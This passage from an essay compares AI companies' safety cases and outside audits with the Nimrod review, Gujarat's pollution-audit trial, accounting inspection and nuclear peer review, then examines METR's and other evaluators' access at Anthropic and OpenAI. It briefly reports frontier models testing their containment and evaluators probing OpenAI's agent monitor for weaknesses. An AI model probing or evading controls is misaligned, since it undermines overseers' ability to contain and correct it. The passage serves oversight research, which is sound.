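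OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the barriers meant to contain them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These facts could support a safety argument based on safeguards, but a reviewer should ask what a model could do in 35 seconds and how long a person would take to give the order.

Google DeepMind made safety cases part of its policy earlier. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. The company also promised to update the case after release. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

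Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. Both the name and the approach are close to what Haddon-Cave wanted. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic could raise its risk rating, whereas authors who have to conclude that a system is safe have no easy way to report that it has become somewhat less safe. A risk report can still be too optimistic, and its authors work for the company that wants to sell the model.

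### Who can reject a safety case

At OpenAI, the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards for a model or halt its release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter also said that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review.

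Those requests show that the committee sometimes uses its power, but they were requests to delay models, and OpenAI made them public only through a court case. None of the three companies appears to have announced rejecting a safety case.

A lack of rejections is hard to interpret. Wilkinson argues that a regulator with the power to refuse may rarely need to use it, because operators fix problems beforehand. A reviewer who approves everything would produce the same record. A list of what a company changed while preparing its case would be more informative. The offshore operator that spent £6 million on its pipes, for example, could cite the new valves. An AI company could report that it had removed a tool, restricted access or retrained a model because the argument for safety had failed.

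A new offshore oil platform cannot start work until an outside regulator accepts its safety case, while AI companies' own managers and boards decide whether their safety cases are good enough. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its release.

### How close is the comparison with Nimrod?

AI companies avoid one of the Nimrod's problems, because the people who write the safety case can talk to the people who built the model, and their colleagues often use it every day. But BAE also knew its own aircraft and still got basic facts wrong. Technical knowledge helps only if safety case writers check their beliefs and ask those who see the system in use. For an AI model, that includes customers, whose requests may be quite unlike the developer's tests.

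The resemblance is closer on independence. The Nimrod's outside adviser did not read the reports, and the project team that accepted the work was also responsible for getting it done. AI companies' internal reviewers may be far more diligent, but they too work for an organisation that wants a favourable answer. Some companies now give outside evaluators access, which helps if they can see the evidence and publish their disagreements.

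The pressure on the Nimrod's managers came mainly from budget cuts and reorganisation. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes repeated demands for savings at the ministry. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former officer who remembered that managers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

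AI companies have plenty of money but less time. Anthropic released new leading models in June, September and November 2026, about one every two and a half months. At that rate, if a safety case took as long as the Nimrod's, the company would release about 19 more models before finishing it. Companies therefore have to write safety cases quickly and reuse earlier work. Reuse is reasonable where the facts have not changed, but the Military Aviation Authority warns that when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, people may have stopped thinking about the particular system. A reviewer could start by comparing the new case with the last one and questioning every assumption the company copied without retesting.

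## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The Nimrod's independent adviser was an outside company, yet it signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it. An outside auditor helps only if they have a reason to look carefully and to report bad news. The best evidence on how to give auditors that reason comes from a trial with factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

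Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the state's High Court had designed the system with several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and anyone who filed a false report could lose the right to work as an auditor.

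*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow up on them.

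The researchers and the regulator then changed the rules for 233 randomly chosen plants for two years, and left another 240 under the old system. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
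- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the remeasurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings were false passes, many of them just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

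The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, which include cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

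### Which change made the difference

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others. An auditor who is only paid more can keep the extra money and still file a false report. Remeasurement works poorly if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. Random assignment accomplishes little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They also found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years, not from a separate random test.

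Checking a fifth of the readings deters cheating because an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one remeasured. An auditor with ten plants who fell from the best-paid group to the worst-paid would also lose 175,000 rupees a year.

The trial has other limitations. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly that day. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, whereas a permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget. Two years may be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the new rules. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, apparently because it found the results convincing.

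Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned the agencies at random.

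### Inspecting the accountants

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors but still let companies choose and pay them. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

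The board's inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select some of each firm's audits and examine the files to see whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so the board could inspect only some of these auditors. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began,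 which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Neither study is as convincing as the Gujarat trial. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits. An auditor who expects an inspection has a reason to warn too often that a client may not survive, so a warning can reflect caution rather than accuracy. Inspection has not made audits reliably good, either. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023. They concentrate on risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

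Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the board who passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff improved the files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for staff cheating on internal training exams. In Gujarat, by contrast, the people who remeasured pollution came from colleges that never competed for the same audits, and the plants did not know which readings these people would check.

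Even so, an inspector who can demand any file is a threat to an auditor who copies reports, as the auditors of Delve's customers allegedly did.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the ratings privately with the companies' chief executives, so each learns how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges less to insure plants with better ratings.

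Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies would agree to this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at another owner's plant. The companies that employed the inspectors therefore had a reason to want strict inspections of other companies, unlike TRUSTe, which lost little if the owner of a website with its seal misbehaved.

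American reactors have become much more reliable since then. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident. Because every nuclear company joined INPO, researchers have no comparison group to separate the effect of peer inspection from that of regulation.

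Peer pressure can also be slow. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was at fault, and its top executives soon left. The shutdown probably made INPO's message much harder to ignore. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

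INPO keeps its ratings confidential. Plant staff may speak more openly as a result, but the people who live nearby have to trust that somebody will act on a bad rating.

The closest equivalent in AI is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. It tested how the models behaved, not the companies' safety practices, and it led to no ratings or insurance discounts. Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI. A power company in Ohio lost nothing when one in Florida copied its maintenance routine, but AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

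### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

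Anthropic compares this to the way regulators place resident examiners in large banks. Those examiners have similar access but more authority, because a bank cannot send them home and they work for an agency that can punish it. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? | Can the audited company end the arrangement? |
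|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | No |
| US company accounts | The company | The company | The PCAOB | It can change auditors but must have one |
| Nuclear peer review | INPO | Member companies | No outside body, though the NRC inspects plants separately | Yes, but it would lose its insurance |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody with formal authority | Yes |

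METR's main advantage is its funding. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It doesn't seem short of money either, as METR's *Updates* for August lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months. If METR lost a client, it would lose no fees, but it would lose the access it needs for this kind of work. It also uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies in the form of tokens.

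Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He may be right, but the few people who can assess frontier models tend to know one another, so a strict ban on such ties could leave nobody qualified to do the job.

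### What METR could publish

METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic began in August, before the new terms, and Anthropic kept wider powers over it. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

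According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But readers can't check how METR reached its estimate, so its independence matters more.

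Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. The plan included checking how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. By contrast, a plant in the Gujarat trial could not cancel a measurement. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discussed a role with one member of METR's team and offered them the job. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

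Despite these pressures, METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reported that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

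One disagreement was over how Anthropic's public report for August described the speed-up in research from AI. The report called it large but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, but only someone who could see both versions would have known how close the estimate was to two.

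Redactions don't always matter this much. METR also assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Research speed is probably among the hardest subjects to audit in public, because the evidence includes the methods that competitors most want to know.

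Anthropic's new terms will not be properly tested until a report's conclusion could delay a profitable model. So far METR has agreed with the company that the overall risk was low, and has disagreed mostly about wording, evidence and warning thresholds.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

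Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo was to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. They planned to look for such attempts during training, evaluations and use by OpenAI's staff, and to ask whether anyone would notice them in a model's reasoning.

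NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it did not meet the promise, but he praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

By early December Apollo was complaining as well. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

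Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without such an explanation, a narrow audit can look like a broad one. If Apollo found nothing wrong in one part of one model's training, OpenAI could truthfully say that an independent assessor found no problem.

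In a separate exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified the fixes. Having the same two people repeat the attacks would be an easy way to check.

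### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels so that nobody mistakes a narrow audit for a thorough one.

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
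| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The last level shows how much current audits rely on trust. If a company today hid a model or gave an auditor altered records, the auditor might not find out. A company might also advertise "a passed audit" without mentioning the level. Buyers often treat any SOC 2 report as a certificate, so the scale will only help if customers learn to ask which level an audit reached.

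Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. They would also make auditors disclose financial relationships, stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and require a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms. The KPMG scandal and Anthropic's job offer show why this wait might be useful. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

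To check the auditors, they recommend a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. One way to assess quality is for a second team to repeat part of an audit without seeing the first team's results, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This should work well for test scores, since the second team can run the same model on the same tasks. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stressed, in discussing METR's access, that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team is less useful for a judgment such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", because two competent teams could disagree and nobody could measure which was right.

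The proposal warns that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". At least nine of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate, insure or certify AI (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1). They probably know more than most people about what audits need, but they would also benefit if audits became compulsory. Brundage and colleagues note that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim.

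### Licensed verifiers and the British roadmap

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators and make companies buy their services. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting them.

SB 813, a California bill of 2025, applied a version of this idea. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and developers. The original version would also have given certified developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. A staff member of Fathom, a non-profit that promoted the bill, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

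Licensing would let the state refuse to approve a verifier, whereas nobody could refuse anyone the use of the word "agile". But if developers could choose among several licensed verifiers, each verifier would have a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did. A legal defence makes this worse by making a false pass more valuable. For example, a company that expects $50 million in claims would gain far more from a lenient verifier than from a lower fee. The attorney general could withdraw a verifier's licence, but would first need to discover the leniency, which requires something like Gujarat's remeasurements.

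Other bills went less far or failed. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor. In Congress, the VET AI Act would have asked the standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidelines for assurance and an advisory committee to recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that provide it.

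The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025 compared certifying assurance professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting assurance firms. The government thought it was too early for the last two because the technical standards they would depend on were still immature, so it preferred to begin with professionals. It planned to bring experts together to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills the job requires, as a first step towards a certificate or register. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

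Working out the skills before selling the certificate is better than the order used for the ScrumMaster certificate. Professional certification could also help buyers avoid incompetent auditors. It would do less about dishonest ones, since Gujarat's auditors needed relevant degrees and regular recertification and still filed false reports. A code of ethics might help a little, but none of the three options changes who hires and pays the auditor.

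### Secrets, staff and standards

Giving an outsider access to a company's secrets creates another way for them to be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A theft from an auditor that held details of several companies' models could be much more serious, so some of the restrictions that frustrate assessors are sensible.

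Qualified people are also scarce. METR lists 27 technical staff, but it would take 72 assessors to place a team of six at each of the twelve companies with a published safety policy. Hiring quickly would bring in less experienced people, who may find it easier to complete a checklist than to challenge a company's engineers.

This shortage also makes Gujarat's method harder to copy. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, so a plant had little idea which one it would be randomly assigned. If only three organisations can assess a frontier model, a company can get to know them all, and each will want to stay on good terms with every company. Random assignment would still prevent a company from always choosing the friendliest of the three.

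Standards fixed early can also become outdated. METR used to concentrate on what AI agents can do, and has more recently begun to study whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. A detailed audit standard written in 2023 would probably have covered agents' capabilities much better than their unintended actions, and auditors with a long list of required tests might have had little time for new ones. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want its conclusions to expire automatically when key assumptions no longer hold.

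A government could decide now who assigns auditors, who pays them and how often a second team repeats their work, without waiting for the technical standards. It could leave the choice of tests open. The rules about auditors would not become outdated when the next model came out.
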